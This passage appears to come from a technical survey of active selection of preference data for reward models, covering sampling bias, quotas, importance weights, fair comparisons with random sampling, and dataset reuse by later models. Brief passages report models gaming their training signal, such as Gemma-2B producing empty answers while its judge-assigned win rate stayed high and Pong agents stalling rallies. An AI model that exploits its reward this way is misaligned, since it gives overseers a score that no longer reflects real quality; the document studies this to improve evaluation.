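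Quotas change the mix of labels, so the developer has to decide how much each group should count. Weights of 0.5 for the group's labels and 1.125 for the others restore the original proportions, and the effective number of labels falls only from 500 to about 471. If the rule also chose comparisons actively within each quota, the developer has to multiply these weights by the ordinary selection weights.

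Weighting alone can't make one prediction fit two groups that disagree. In the 74% example, if the minority supplied 20% of the judgements, the unweighted prediction would be 68%, still 48 points too high for the minority. To fit both, the model needs some information about the group or the individual. *PAFO* (2026) trains a reward model on everyone's data, which mostly teaches it the majority's preferences, and then trains a separate copy further on each minority group's data. This requires group labels and enough comparisons from each minority. A quota can provide those comparisons.

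Anahideh and colleagues point out that the actively selected labels can't be used to estimate fairness, so the developer also needs random audit labels for each group. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) describes a suitable measure for preferences, which counts a reward model as fair if it ranks pairs correctly about equally often for every group.

A random audit of 400 comparisons contains about 40 from a group that makes up 10% of the data. If accuracy is near 70%, the margin of error on the accuracy gap between this group and everyone else is about 15 points, so the audit would miss most gaps. With 200 comparisons from the group and 200 from everyone else, the margin falls to about 9 points. The developer should report the number of labels and the margin next to each group's accuracy, and shouldn't describe a gap smaller than its margin as evidence of equal treatment.

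Lower accuracy for one group doesn't always mean that selection neglected it. If a group's members split 60–40 on every comparison, no model can predict more than 60% of their choices. The developer can check for this by showing some comparisons to two members of the same group, who in this example would agree only 52% of the time. Checking calibration within each group also helps, because a good model can be calibrated even when people are hard to predict.

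### When group membership is unknown

Often the developer doesn't know who belongs to which group, and may have good privacy reasons not to ask. Anonymous judge identifiers still let the developer measure how often each judge agrees with the model. In the 74% example, the model always favours A, so majority judges agree with it about 80% of the time and minority judges about 20%. With 50 answers from each judge, the standard error is about 6 points, and the two groups would be easy to tell apart. The developer would need several hundred answers from each judge to distinguish one whose answers the model predicts 60% of the time from one whose answers it predicts 70% of the time.

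The developer can repeat the earlier coverage check on prompts, grouping them by language, region or topic. These categories only roughly indicate which group a person belongs to, and Kirk and colleagues found that every topic attracted a varied mix of people. The developer should again choose some queries at random and can choose others with discriminative active learning, though Silcock and Löwe tested that method on only two datasets and one classifier.

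None of these methods can find a group that is absent from both the pool and the judges. Developers have to address that through recruitment. Kirk and colleagues set up 33 separate country studies because the recruitment platform's workers were concentrated in Europe and North America. Their sample still contained only English speakers and had too many white, Western and educated people.

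## Testing active selection against random sampling

Correcting sampling bias with random draws, quotas or importance weights gives up some of the labels that active selection is meant to save. Before using these methods, a developer should check that active selection beats random sampling on their own kind of data. If it does worse, they also need to know whether sampling bias is the reason, because these methods do little about other faults, such as a poor estimate of the model's uncertainty.

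### Setting up a fair test

The developer collects labels and trains a reward model twice, once with the acquisition rule and once with uniform random draws. Both arms use the same pool, starting labels, budget and training procedure, and the developer should spend equal effort tuning each. The cheapest version of the test uses a dataset that judges have already labelled in full. The developer hides the labels and reveals only those for the pairs each arm selects, as Melo and colleagues did when they found that BAL-PM needed a third fewer labels than random sampling.

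The developer then scores both reward models on the same random audit set rather than on the active arm's own labels, because a biased model can still fit those labels well.

An actively selected sample may outperform a random one of the same size for reasons other than the criterion used to select it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes training on prompts where several AI judges disagree, and treats a random subset of the same pool as the "minimum causal control". Prompts with high disagreement may also have longer answers, so the protocol adds control groups that match the active sample on such features. One group matches the judges' initial average scores but ignores how much they disagreed, to separate the effect of disagreement from that of training on harder examples. Of these controls, the pilot results cover only the random subset.

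Each arm needs several runs with different random seeds. Suppose active selection truly improves accuracy by one percentage point, and accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With five runs per arm, the standard error of the difference is 1.5 × √(2/5), or 0.95 points, so the test will usually miss the gain. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 35 runs per arm. Giving each pair of runs the same starting labels removes some of the noise, so fewer runs are needed.

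The developer should report results for each task as well as the average, because small gains on the other tasks can mask a severe loss on one. However, testing five models with three selection rules on twelve tasks makes 180 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about nine would look significant even if selection had no effect.

The advantage of active selection also depends on the number of starting labels. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) tested choosing queries by ensemble disagreement on a simulated running robot. This beat random queries whether the ensemble began with 25, 50 or 100 labels, but the gain was clearest at 50, where it scored 41.6 against 34.2. The paper suggests that 25 labels were too few for the ensemble to estimate disagreement, while 100 were enough to train a good reward model without any active queries. Testing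 with only one starting number could therefore make the method look much better or worse than it usually is.

### Working out why active selection lost

Average loss alone isn't enough to identify the cause of a gap. In the length example, the one-parameter model's average loss in deployment is 0.641 after random sampling and 0.693 when half the labels come from yes-or-no questions, a gap of 0.052. In the medicine example, the model's loss on dose questions is 2.9 instead of 0.50. These questions make up 2% of the pool, so the increase adds 0.048 to the average. The two gaps are almost equal, but the first arises because the length model has the wrong form and the second because the medicine model lacks labels.

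Extra arms can distinguish these cases. The table gives the losses in the length example without chance errors, which add between 0.001 and 0.003 with 400 labels.

| Sample | One parameter for length | Separate parameter for each question type |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.641 | 0.611 |
| Active | 0.693 | 0.611 |
| Active, reweighted | 0.641 | 0.611 |
| Active, with a fifth of the labels drawn at random | 0.675 | 0.611 |

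Reweighting and the more flexible model each close the gap, and together these results suggest sampling bias in a misspecified model. The developer has to fit the flexible model to the random sample as well, because it may do better on any data. Here it lowers the random arm's loss by 0.030, and the evidence of bias is that the gap between the arms shrinks from 0.052 to zero. Sloman and colleagues' simulation of choices among gambles was convincing because they also ran both kinds of sampling with a correct model and with a wrong one.

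In the medicine example, neither reweighting nor a more flexible model would help, because there are no dose labels to reweight or fit. A random share probably would help, because it could include some dose labels. Because the random share helps in both examples, an improvement from it is only weak evidence about the cause, though the random share may be the most useful arm in practice.

The test can include a reweighted arm only if the developer recorded the selection probabilities. If reweighting doesn't help a large neural network, that is only weak evidence against sampling bias.

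Noisy answers to close comparisons can also make active selection perform worse than random sampling. If the only problem is that near-ties carry less information, the gap between the arms narrows as labels accumulate. In the length example, the gap would instead stay at about 0.052 with 40,000 labels. The developer should therefore compare the arms at several points during collection. They can also rerun the test with a simulated judge that makes no mistakes. If the gap disappears, noise is the likely cause.

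When uncertainty estimates are poor, active selection usually does about as well as random sampling, because the comparisons it chooses are not much better than random ones. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) found no significant improvement over random sampling when an ensemble of language reward models chose from real human comparisons. The researchers then looked for the reason in synthetic data, where they knew exactly how noisy the answers were. Even in the best case, the ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly correlated with the model's actual error. They consider this the likely explanation and do not attribute the result to sampling bias. A stronger test of their explanation would be to repeat the selection with better uncertainty estimates and see whether it improved on random sampling.

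### The first large test, on robots and games

Researchers had mixed results with active selection from the start of modern reward modelling. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari game players on comparisons between video clips one or two seconds long. They normally fitted three reward models, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and requested comparisons for the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most.

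Christiano and colleagues then repeated the training with random queries. The robot tasks used 700 simulated answers and five runs each, and the games used 5,500 answers and three runs each. On some tasks, choosing queries by disagreement led to worse performance than choosing them at random. Christiano and colleagues called their uncertainty estimate crude and suggested choosing queries by the expected value of the information instead, but they didn't test what caused the losses. Their simulated judge always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, so mistaken answers can't explain the losses, but sampling bias, poor uncertainty estimates or redundant batches could.

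The same experiments show clearer harm from unrepresentative data, although the acquisition rule didn't cause it. When the researchers collected every comparison at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the true reward, because the agent's behaviour later changed. In Pong, this sometimes produced players that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so rallies went on indefinitely.

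In his master's thesis, *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, Clarke (2019) tested seven possible explanations for the mixed results. They included oversized batches, poor uncertainty estimates and reward models that were too easy to learn, but not sampling bias. On a simple task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, Clarke tried four acquisition rules and found no significant difference from random selection. The scores varied so much that he averaged 40 runs. Retraining the reward model from scratch after each batch improved results for both active and random selection, so it didn't explain why active selection gave no gain.

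Clarke concluded that the result depends on how many comparisons a good reward model needs and how often the agent produces informative behaviour. The shortlist that Christiano and colleagues used shows why the frequency matters. If a developer draws 500 candidate pairs and chooses 50 to label, even a perfect rule for recognising informative pairs can select only those that are among the 500.

| Share of pairs that are informative | Expected number in 50 random labels | Expected number in 50 actively chosen labels |
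|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 50 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 25 |
| 0.01% | 0.005 | 0.05 |

When half the pairs are informative, even a perfect selection rule can find only twice as many as random sampling. When informative pairs are extremely rare, the shortlist contains one only about 5% of the time, so both arms almost always miss them. Active selection can help most when informative pairs are uncommon but still reach the shortlist.

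### Twelve control tasks and five kinds of uncertainty

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* comes close to the fair test described above. It compares five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, each with active and random queries. Its 12 tasks, from the public D4RL benchmark, involve robots that run, a robot hand that twirls a pen, and mazes. Each task had a pool of 150,000 comparisons, eight starting labels, a budget of 60 queries, and 3,000 held-out comparisons for scoring. The main experiments used 12 seeds per task.

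The main results use expected information gain as the acquisition rule. The score measures how well the reward model predicts the held-out comparisons, averaged throughout collection.

| How the model estimates its uncertainty | Active score minus random score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | +0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation (a normal distribution around the fitted parameters) | +0.04 | 0.011 |
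| Random sampling of the last layer's parameters | +0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF, the paper's own method | +0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout (switching off random parts of the network) | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Active selection clearly helped the ensemble and helped two other methods less. The researchers conclude that PreferenceEKF did about equally well with active and random queries. PreferenceEKF tracks uncertainty in a small subspace of the network's parameters using a Kalman filter, a standard tool for updating estimates one observation at a time. It scored 0.05 above the active ensemble with active queries and about 0.04 above it with random queries. In these tests, a better way of fitting the model improved scores more than a better choice of comparisons did.

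When the researchers switched to disagreement or uncertainty sampling, active selection no longer helped PreferenceEKF or the method that sampled the last layer. Under the disagreement rule, PreferenceEKF did far worse than with random queries on two tasks, one with the pen and one with a large maze, which lowered its average. The researchers identified these outliers but didn't test what caused them.

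One possible cause is that the paper defines disagreement as the variance of the predicted winner rather than of the predicted probability. If half the models give an option a 51% chance and half give it 49%, this variance is as large as if they had predicted 90% and 10%, but the expected information gain is 0.0002 instead of 0.37. A rule that can't distinguish these cases could use many labels on near-ties. The simulated judge was wrong in roughly 5% to 15% of comparisons, most often when the options were close. Noisy near-ties are therefore at least as plausible an explanation as sampling bias, and a simulated judge without errors would help to separate the two explanations.

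In a further test, the researchers replaced the simulated answers with crowd-sourced human ones, using five seeds. None of the five methods did better with active queries than with random ones, and none predicted the answers well. The researchers suggest that the annotators had conflicting preferences, which the methods couldn't represent. That would make the reward model misspecified, the condition under which sampling bias does lasting harm. But the random arms also fit poorly, so the test doesn't show that selection made the fit worse. Fitting separate parameters for each annotator to both samples would be a direct check.

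The researchers also trained control policies on the learned rewards. The policies performed similarly whichever method had produced the reward, even though the reward models clearly differed in how well they predicted preferences. A developer who finds a gain on the audit set should therefore check whether the final system also improves.

### Online training of language models

*Random Is Hard to Beat* tested active selection as language models learned from comparisons between their own answers. The models had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters and trained by direct preference optimisation on labels from AI judges. The active arm first chose the prompts on which the model's answers were least predictable. It then chose the pairs of answers with the largest gap in implied reward, rather than near-ties, so noisy labels on close comparisons are an unlikely explanation for the paper's results.

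The researchers ran each of 27 combinations of task, judge and model with three seeds. They measured the win rate, which is how often the judge preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's. They also measured the average change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, to see whether training had damaged the model's general abilities. The rows below show how much the results varied.

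| Task, judge and model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmark change, random (points) | Benchmark change, active (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.85 | 0.66 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 0.55 | 0.76 | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.93 | 0.72 | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Instruction following, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 0.49 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
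| Instruction following, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.81 | 0.44 | +1.1 | −9.4 |

Random selection had the higher win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations, while active selection had the better benchmark change in 16. Many of these differences are too small or too variable to mean much, but some are clear. In the first row, the gap of 0.19 in win rate is about 20 times its standard error. In the second row, active selection's advantage of 0.21 is only 1.3 times its standard error, because the three runs differed so much.

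The win rate could rise while the model's answers got worse. Gemma-2B trained with the Beaver judge at first wrote answers of about 200 characters. After 500 steps, all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet its win rate was above 0.70. With a weaker judge, some models gave answers that had nothing to do with the question. A test that scores both arms with the judge that trained them can therefore favor a model that has gotten worse. New human labels on a random sample of the systems' answers would expose this, since people would rarely prefer an empty answer.

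The researchers found the clearest benefit of active selection in settings where models tended to collapse, such as Gemma-2B on harmlessness, but the evidence is thin. In the second row of the table, the random arm's average and spread are consistent with two ordinary runs and one that lost about 28 points. In the last row, the active arm's results are consistent with two ordinary runs and one that lost about 31 points. Across all 27 combinations, the standard deviation of the benchmark change exceeded 10 points in six random arms and three active arms. Active selection may make collapse less common, but three seeds are too few to measure how often a rare event occurs.

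*Random Is Hard to Beat* suggests that active selection brought no gain because the model's own current answers already make an informative pool and because pretrained models need little further teaching. It doesn't attribute the result to sampling bias, and the researchers tested neither explanation. A developer could test the first by adding older or more repetitive answers to the pool and checking whether active selection then beats random sampling. BAL-PM's gains came from a pool with many repeated prompts, which fits that explanation, although the two studies differ in many other ways.

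Online training also makes bias harder to isolate. After the first update, each arm draws comparisons from its own model's answers, so the pools differ. The test still shows which complete procedure works better. To study the acquisition rule alone, the developer could save the pool from one point in training and run both selection methods on it.

The experiment tested only one active selection rule, and the choice of rule can reverse the result. In Du and colleagues' Chatbot Arena test, uncertainty sampling did worse than random selection, while three other rules did better. The researchers also left open whether their findings hold for models with 70 billion or more parameters.

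Active selection took about 181 seconds per cycle of querying and training, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. That much extra computing time is hard to justify when an AI judge supplies labels for a cent or two each. It would matter less if each label took a specialist several minutes, but the developer would still need evidence that the chosen comparisons taught the model more than random ones.

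## Reusing the data to train a later model

Developers often keep a preference dataset after replacing the reward model that selected it. They may then train a successor on comparisons that the earlier model, the selector, chose for its own training. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* gives other reasons for reuse. The final model may be too slow to retrain after every batch, or the developer may not choose it until after the data is labeled.

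*On the reusability of samples in active learning* calls a dataset reusable if a later model performs better, on average, when trained on it than when trained on a random sample of the same size. This is a lower standard than requiring the later model to perform as well as it would with data it had chosen itself.

### Why one model's choices may not suit another

The length example shows how data chosen well for one model can be bad for another. Suppose the selector's model has separate length parameters for open-ended and yes-or-no questions. A D-optimal design for this model splits 400 labels evenly between the two types. The even split doesn't hurt this model, but if a later developer uses the same labels to train a model with a single length parameter, that model's loss in deployment is 8% higher than if it had been trained on a random sample.

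A later model is usually larger and more flexible than the one it replaces, but this doesn't provide labels for comparisons the selector never chose, such as those about medicine doses.

A selector may also skip pairs because its model has already learned something that the successor has not. Suppose half the pairs in the pool contain a correct answer and a wrong one, and the other half differ only in tone. The selector starts from a reward model trained on other data, which already predicts judgments about errors with high confidence, so it uses 380 of its 400 labels on tone. A successor that starts from an ordinary language model then has 20 labels for learning how much judges mind errors, whereas a random sample would give it about 200. If judges pick the correct answer 90% of the time, the standard error of that win rate is 6.7 percentage points with 20 labels and 2.1 with 200.

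*On the reusability of samples in active learning* argues from cases like this that no active dataset can suit every later model. Every active rule has to under-sample some cases, and a model that depends on those cases will learn more from random data. Importance weights restore the right proportions on average, but they don't add information about the under-sampled cases. In the tone example, each of the 20 labels would get a weight of 10, so one mistaken judgement would count as ten mistakes.

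The paper demonstrates the problem with two dense clusters of points surrounded by a ring of outliers. A linear model selected the points, and a more flexible classifier was then trained on them with the correct weights. The classifier did consistently worse than when it was trained on randomly selected points, often because one heavily weighted outlier had distorted it. But the effect was hard to produce on purpose, and it didn't appear when the later model was also linear.

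### Early experiments with text

In *Inspecting Sample Reusability for Active Learning* (2011), Katrin Tomanek and Katharina Morik tested reuse on general classification problems and on named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations in text). Many intuitive assumptions about reuse did not hold. Models did not always learn best from data selected by the same kind of model, and whether one kind of model could learn well from another's selections depended on the problem. The study covered only uncertainty sampling.

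Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, studied the same question with neural networks. They used four text classification datasets and three models: a support vector machine (SVM) based on word counts, a convolutional network (CNN) and a recurrent network (LSTM). Each model started with a random 2.5% of the pool and selected more data from it. They then trained every model on each selection. For named entity recognition, they used two datasets and two models, a conditional random field (CRF) and a neural network. They averaged all results over ten runs.

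The table gives some of their results for uncertainty sampling with a fifth of the pool labelled. The scores are accuracy, except in the last row, which uses F1, a measure that penalizes both missed names and false alarms.

| Task | Successor | Random data | Data it chose itself | Data that other models chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | LSTM | 67.2 | 67.0 | 65.1 (SVM), 65.8 (CNN) |
| Subjective or objective sentences | LSTM | 86.7 | 87.6 | 86.3 (SVM), 85.8 (CNN) |
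| Topics of questions | CNN | 76.1 | 77.3 | 77.7 (SVM), 78.0 (LSTM) |
| Customer reviews | CNN | 74.1 | 74.8 | 74.5 (SVM), 71.5 (LSTM) |
| Names in news and web text | CRF | 77.6 | 79.1 | 78.7 (neural network) |

In text classification, active selection beat random sampling in 60.9% of results when the selector and the final model were the same, but in only 37.5% (48 of 128) when they differed. The LSTM was the worst at learning from other models' data, beating its random baseline in 9 of 40 results, compared with 19 of 40 for the CNN. Many of the differences are smaller than a point, but some are large. When a committee of LSTMs selected a fifth of the customer reviews, the LSTM scored 2.6 points below its random baseline and the CNN 8.9 points below its own.

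Transfer worked much better for named entity recognition, where successor models almost always did better with data selected by another model than with randomly sampled data. Lowell and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it agrees with Tomanek and Morik's earlier findings.

### Transfer between pretrained models

Those networks are now obsolete, and later studies used transformers pretrained on large amounts of text. In *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning*, Tsvigun, Shelmanov and colleagues (2022) wanted a small, fast model to select the data and a larger one to do the final task. They used DistilBERT, a compressed copy of the language model BERT, to select training data from a news-topic dataset, a film-review dataset and two name-finding datasets. BERT did no worse with DistilBERT's selections than with its own, but ELECTRA, a model from a different family,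 did clearly worse.

The researchers trained several models on 1% of the news data and compared how uncertain each was about the rest. With one exception, each model's uncertainty was most similar to that of its own compressed or original version, so both models in such a pair would have selected similar examples for labeling. The researchers measure loss as the gap between results with data selected by another model and results with data the model selected itself, so a loss doesn't by itself mean that the other model's data were worse than randomly selected data.

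Tsvigun and colleagues also found a way to remove most of the gap. They trained BERT on the labelled examples that DistilBERT had selected, used BERT to label the rest of the pool, discarded the labels that looked wrong, and trained the successor on everything that remained. This method is riskier for preference data with a blind spot. In the medicine example, the intermediate reward model would label the 200 dose comparisons in favour of the longer answer with 97% confidence, so a filter that drops uncertain labels would keep them all.

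The largest of these experiments directly compared successors with random sampling. In *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023), Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues moved data between BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT. They tested 72 transfers across four text classification datasets and three selection rules, running each with 20 different starting sets. Selection continued in batches of 50 up to 1,500 labels. They scored each transfer by the successor's average performance over the whole run, and again without the first 500 labels.

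| Selection rule | Better than random | No clear difference | Worse than random | The same counts without the first 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty (entropy) | 10 | 3 | 11 | 19, 2, 3 |
| Core-set | 10 | 10 | 4 | 16, 6, 2 |
| BADGE | 20 | 2 | 2 | 21, 3, 0 |
| All three | 40 | 15 | 17 | 56, 11, 5 |

When the selector and the final model were the same, only 2 of 36 results were worse than random over the whole run. Transferring the data to a different model therefore added risk, mostly while the dataset was small. Uncertainty sampling was the riskiest rule at first, and BADGE, which selects examples that are both uncertain and different from each other, was the safest.

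Jelenić and colleagues also measured how closely the selector's batches resembled those the successor would have chosen at the same stage. Transfers went better when the batches were more alike, and the choice of selection rule affected this resemblance more than the choice of models did. The link was weak, with rank correlations from −0.11 to −0.38 across the four datasets, so even the strongest accounts for only about 14% of the variation in ranks. The researchers suspect that the hard cases lie in largely the same regions for different models, but that the hardest ones differ. BADGE spreads each batch across all the hard cases, whereas uncertainty sampling concentrates on a few regions at a time.

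### Preference data chosen by one model and used by others

Melikidze and colleagues tested transfer with preference data, although they designed their experiments to compare selection rules. Their selector's small networks used a 4-billion-parameter reward model from the Qwen3 family, already trained on other preference data. The models they trained on the selected comparisons all started from Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1. One was a new reward model, and others were language models trained by DPO or by two related methods, IPO and SimPO.

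For each prompt, the selector estimates a score and a plausible range for each of 30 candidate answers, and a rule picks two for the judge to compare. Suppose there are only four candidates:

- A has a range of 1.5 to 2.5.
- B has a range of 1.0 to 2.0.
- C has a range of −0.9 to 1.9.
- D has a range of −2.0 to −1.0.

InfoMax picks B and C, the pair whose win probability is least certain. MaxMinLCB picks A, the answer with the best worst-case chance against any rival, and then B, the rival most likely to threaten it. Double Thompson sampling (DTS) draws a random score from each answer's range, picks the answer with the highest score, and repeats until it has two different answers, usually A and B.

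The researchers designed the other two rules. DRTS uses similar random draws but takes the highest-scoring answer from one draw and the lowest-scoring answer from another, while DeltaUCB takes the pair with the highest optimistic estimate of the chance of a win. Both favour A and D. The results below are gains over the starting model. The reward models' scores come from RewardBench 2, and the language models' scores are averages over four benchmarks.

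| Rule | Usual pair in the example | Gain for the reward model | Gain for the language model (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | any | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| InfoMax | B and C | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| DTS | A and B | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| MaxMinLCB | A and B | 0.230 | 0.016 |
| DRTS | A and D | 0.312 | 0.127 |
| DeltaUCB | A and D | 0.339 | 0.120 |

DTS and MaxMinLCB did worse than random selection for both purposes. They are good at finding the best answers, so they mostly compared strong answers with each other. On the judge's five-point scale, winning answers under DTS averaged 4.86 and losing ones 4.58, which left later models few examples of bad answers to learn from. Under DRTS the averages were 4.75 and 1.97, so that dataset would contain few close comparisons to teach a later reward model how to rank two good answers.

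Active selection seems to help language models trained by DPO. In five repeated runs, DRTS averaged a gain of 0.114 and DeltaUCB 0.101, more than twice random selection's 0.046. The benefit for reward models is doubtful, because over the same repeats the two rules gained 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as random selection's single result of 0.278.

The higher figures in the table came from the best of 12 selector settings, which the researchers chose using the same benchmark. Random selection has no settings to tune. If all 12 settings were equally good, the highest-scoring one would still beat the average by chance, by about 0.04 for DRTS and 0.02 for DeltaUCB. However, DRTS and DeltaUCB also beat random selection in five of six comparisons on three other collections of prompts, by 0.02 to 0.04.

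The training method also mattered. With SimPO, random data gave a gain of 0.166 and DRTS data gave 0.181, a difference that could easily be due to chance. InfoMax data slightly improved the language model's mathematics score with DPO, but with IPO it cut the score from 76% to almost zero, while random data raised it. Developers who publish a dataset after testing it with one training method therefore can't assume that it will be safe with another.

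All of these results involved a transfer because the selector and the final models came from different families. The researchers didn't let Tulu 3 select its own data, so the experiment can't show how much the transfer hurt the results. They also used the rules only to choose which answers to compare, not which prompts to use, so the full datasets couldn't miss a whole kind of prompt, as happened in the medicine example.

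### What to publish with the dataset

A later user who receives only the comparisons and the judges' answers can't tell which cases are missing or why. Developers can prevent this by publishing five more things, most of which are easy to record during collection.

With the selection probability of each comparison, users can compute importance weights for their own deployment mix instead of the original developer's. If the selection rule always took the top-scoring comparisons, the developer should document this so that nobody tries to correct the data by weighting.

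The unlabelled pool shows what the selector passed over. In the medicine example, a user who finds no dose questions in the labelled data can't tell whether the pool had none or the selector skipped them all. With the pool, they can see that there were 200 and pay to have some of them labelled. They can also run their own selection rule on the pool or label it automatically, as Tsvigun and colleagues did. If privacy rules out publishing the text, counts by topic and language are a partial substitute.

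The information identifying the selector should include its exact version, the acquisition rule and its settings, and any preference data it had already learned from. In the tone example, that last item would let a user see that the selector had skipped errors because it had already learned to recognize them. If the weights are also public, the user can compare the selector's uncertainty on the pool with that of their own model. Close agreement is a mildly encouraging sign for transfer, but it may also mean that the two models miss the same errors.

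A randomly selected portion of the data lets the user test whether the active data help their model. Lowell and colleagues point out that nobody can judge active selection afterwards without such a sample. Suppose 2,000 of a dataset's 10,000 labels are random. The user trains one model on 1,000 of the random labels and another on the first 1,000 active ones, then tests both on the remaining 1,000 random labels. If the models disagree about 200 of the test comparisons, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 1.4 points, so the user could reliably detect only a gap of about 4 points or more. The developer has to mark the random labels during collection, because nobody can identify them later.

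Knowing the order in which the labels were collected makes that test possible. The selector's later choices depended on earlier answers, so 1,000 labels drawn from the whole active portion would not match those it would have collected with a budget of 1,000. Given Jelenić and colleagues' results, a user whose model does badly on the first 1,000 should repeat the test with more active labels before rejecting the dataset, adding importance-weighted random labels to the comparison set if necessary.

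With the order and the pool, the user can also check for a mismatch without buying labels. They train their own model on the labels collected up to a given batch, have it choose the next batch from the comparisons still unlabelled at that point, and compare its choices with the selector's. If the two differ most on one kind of comparison, the user should buy labels for that kind first.
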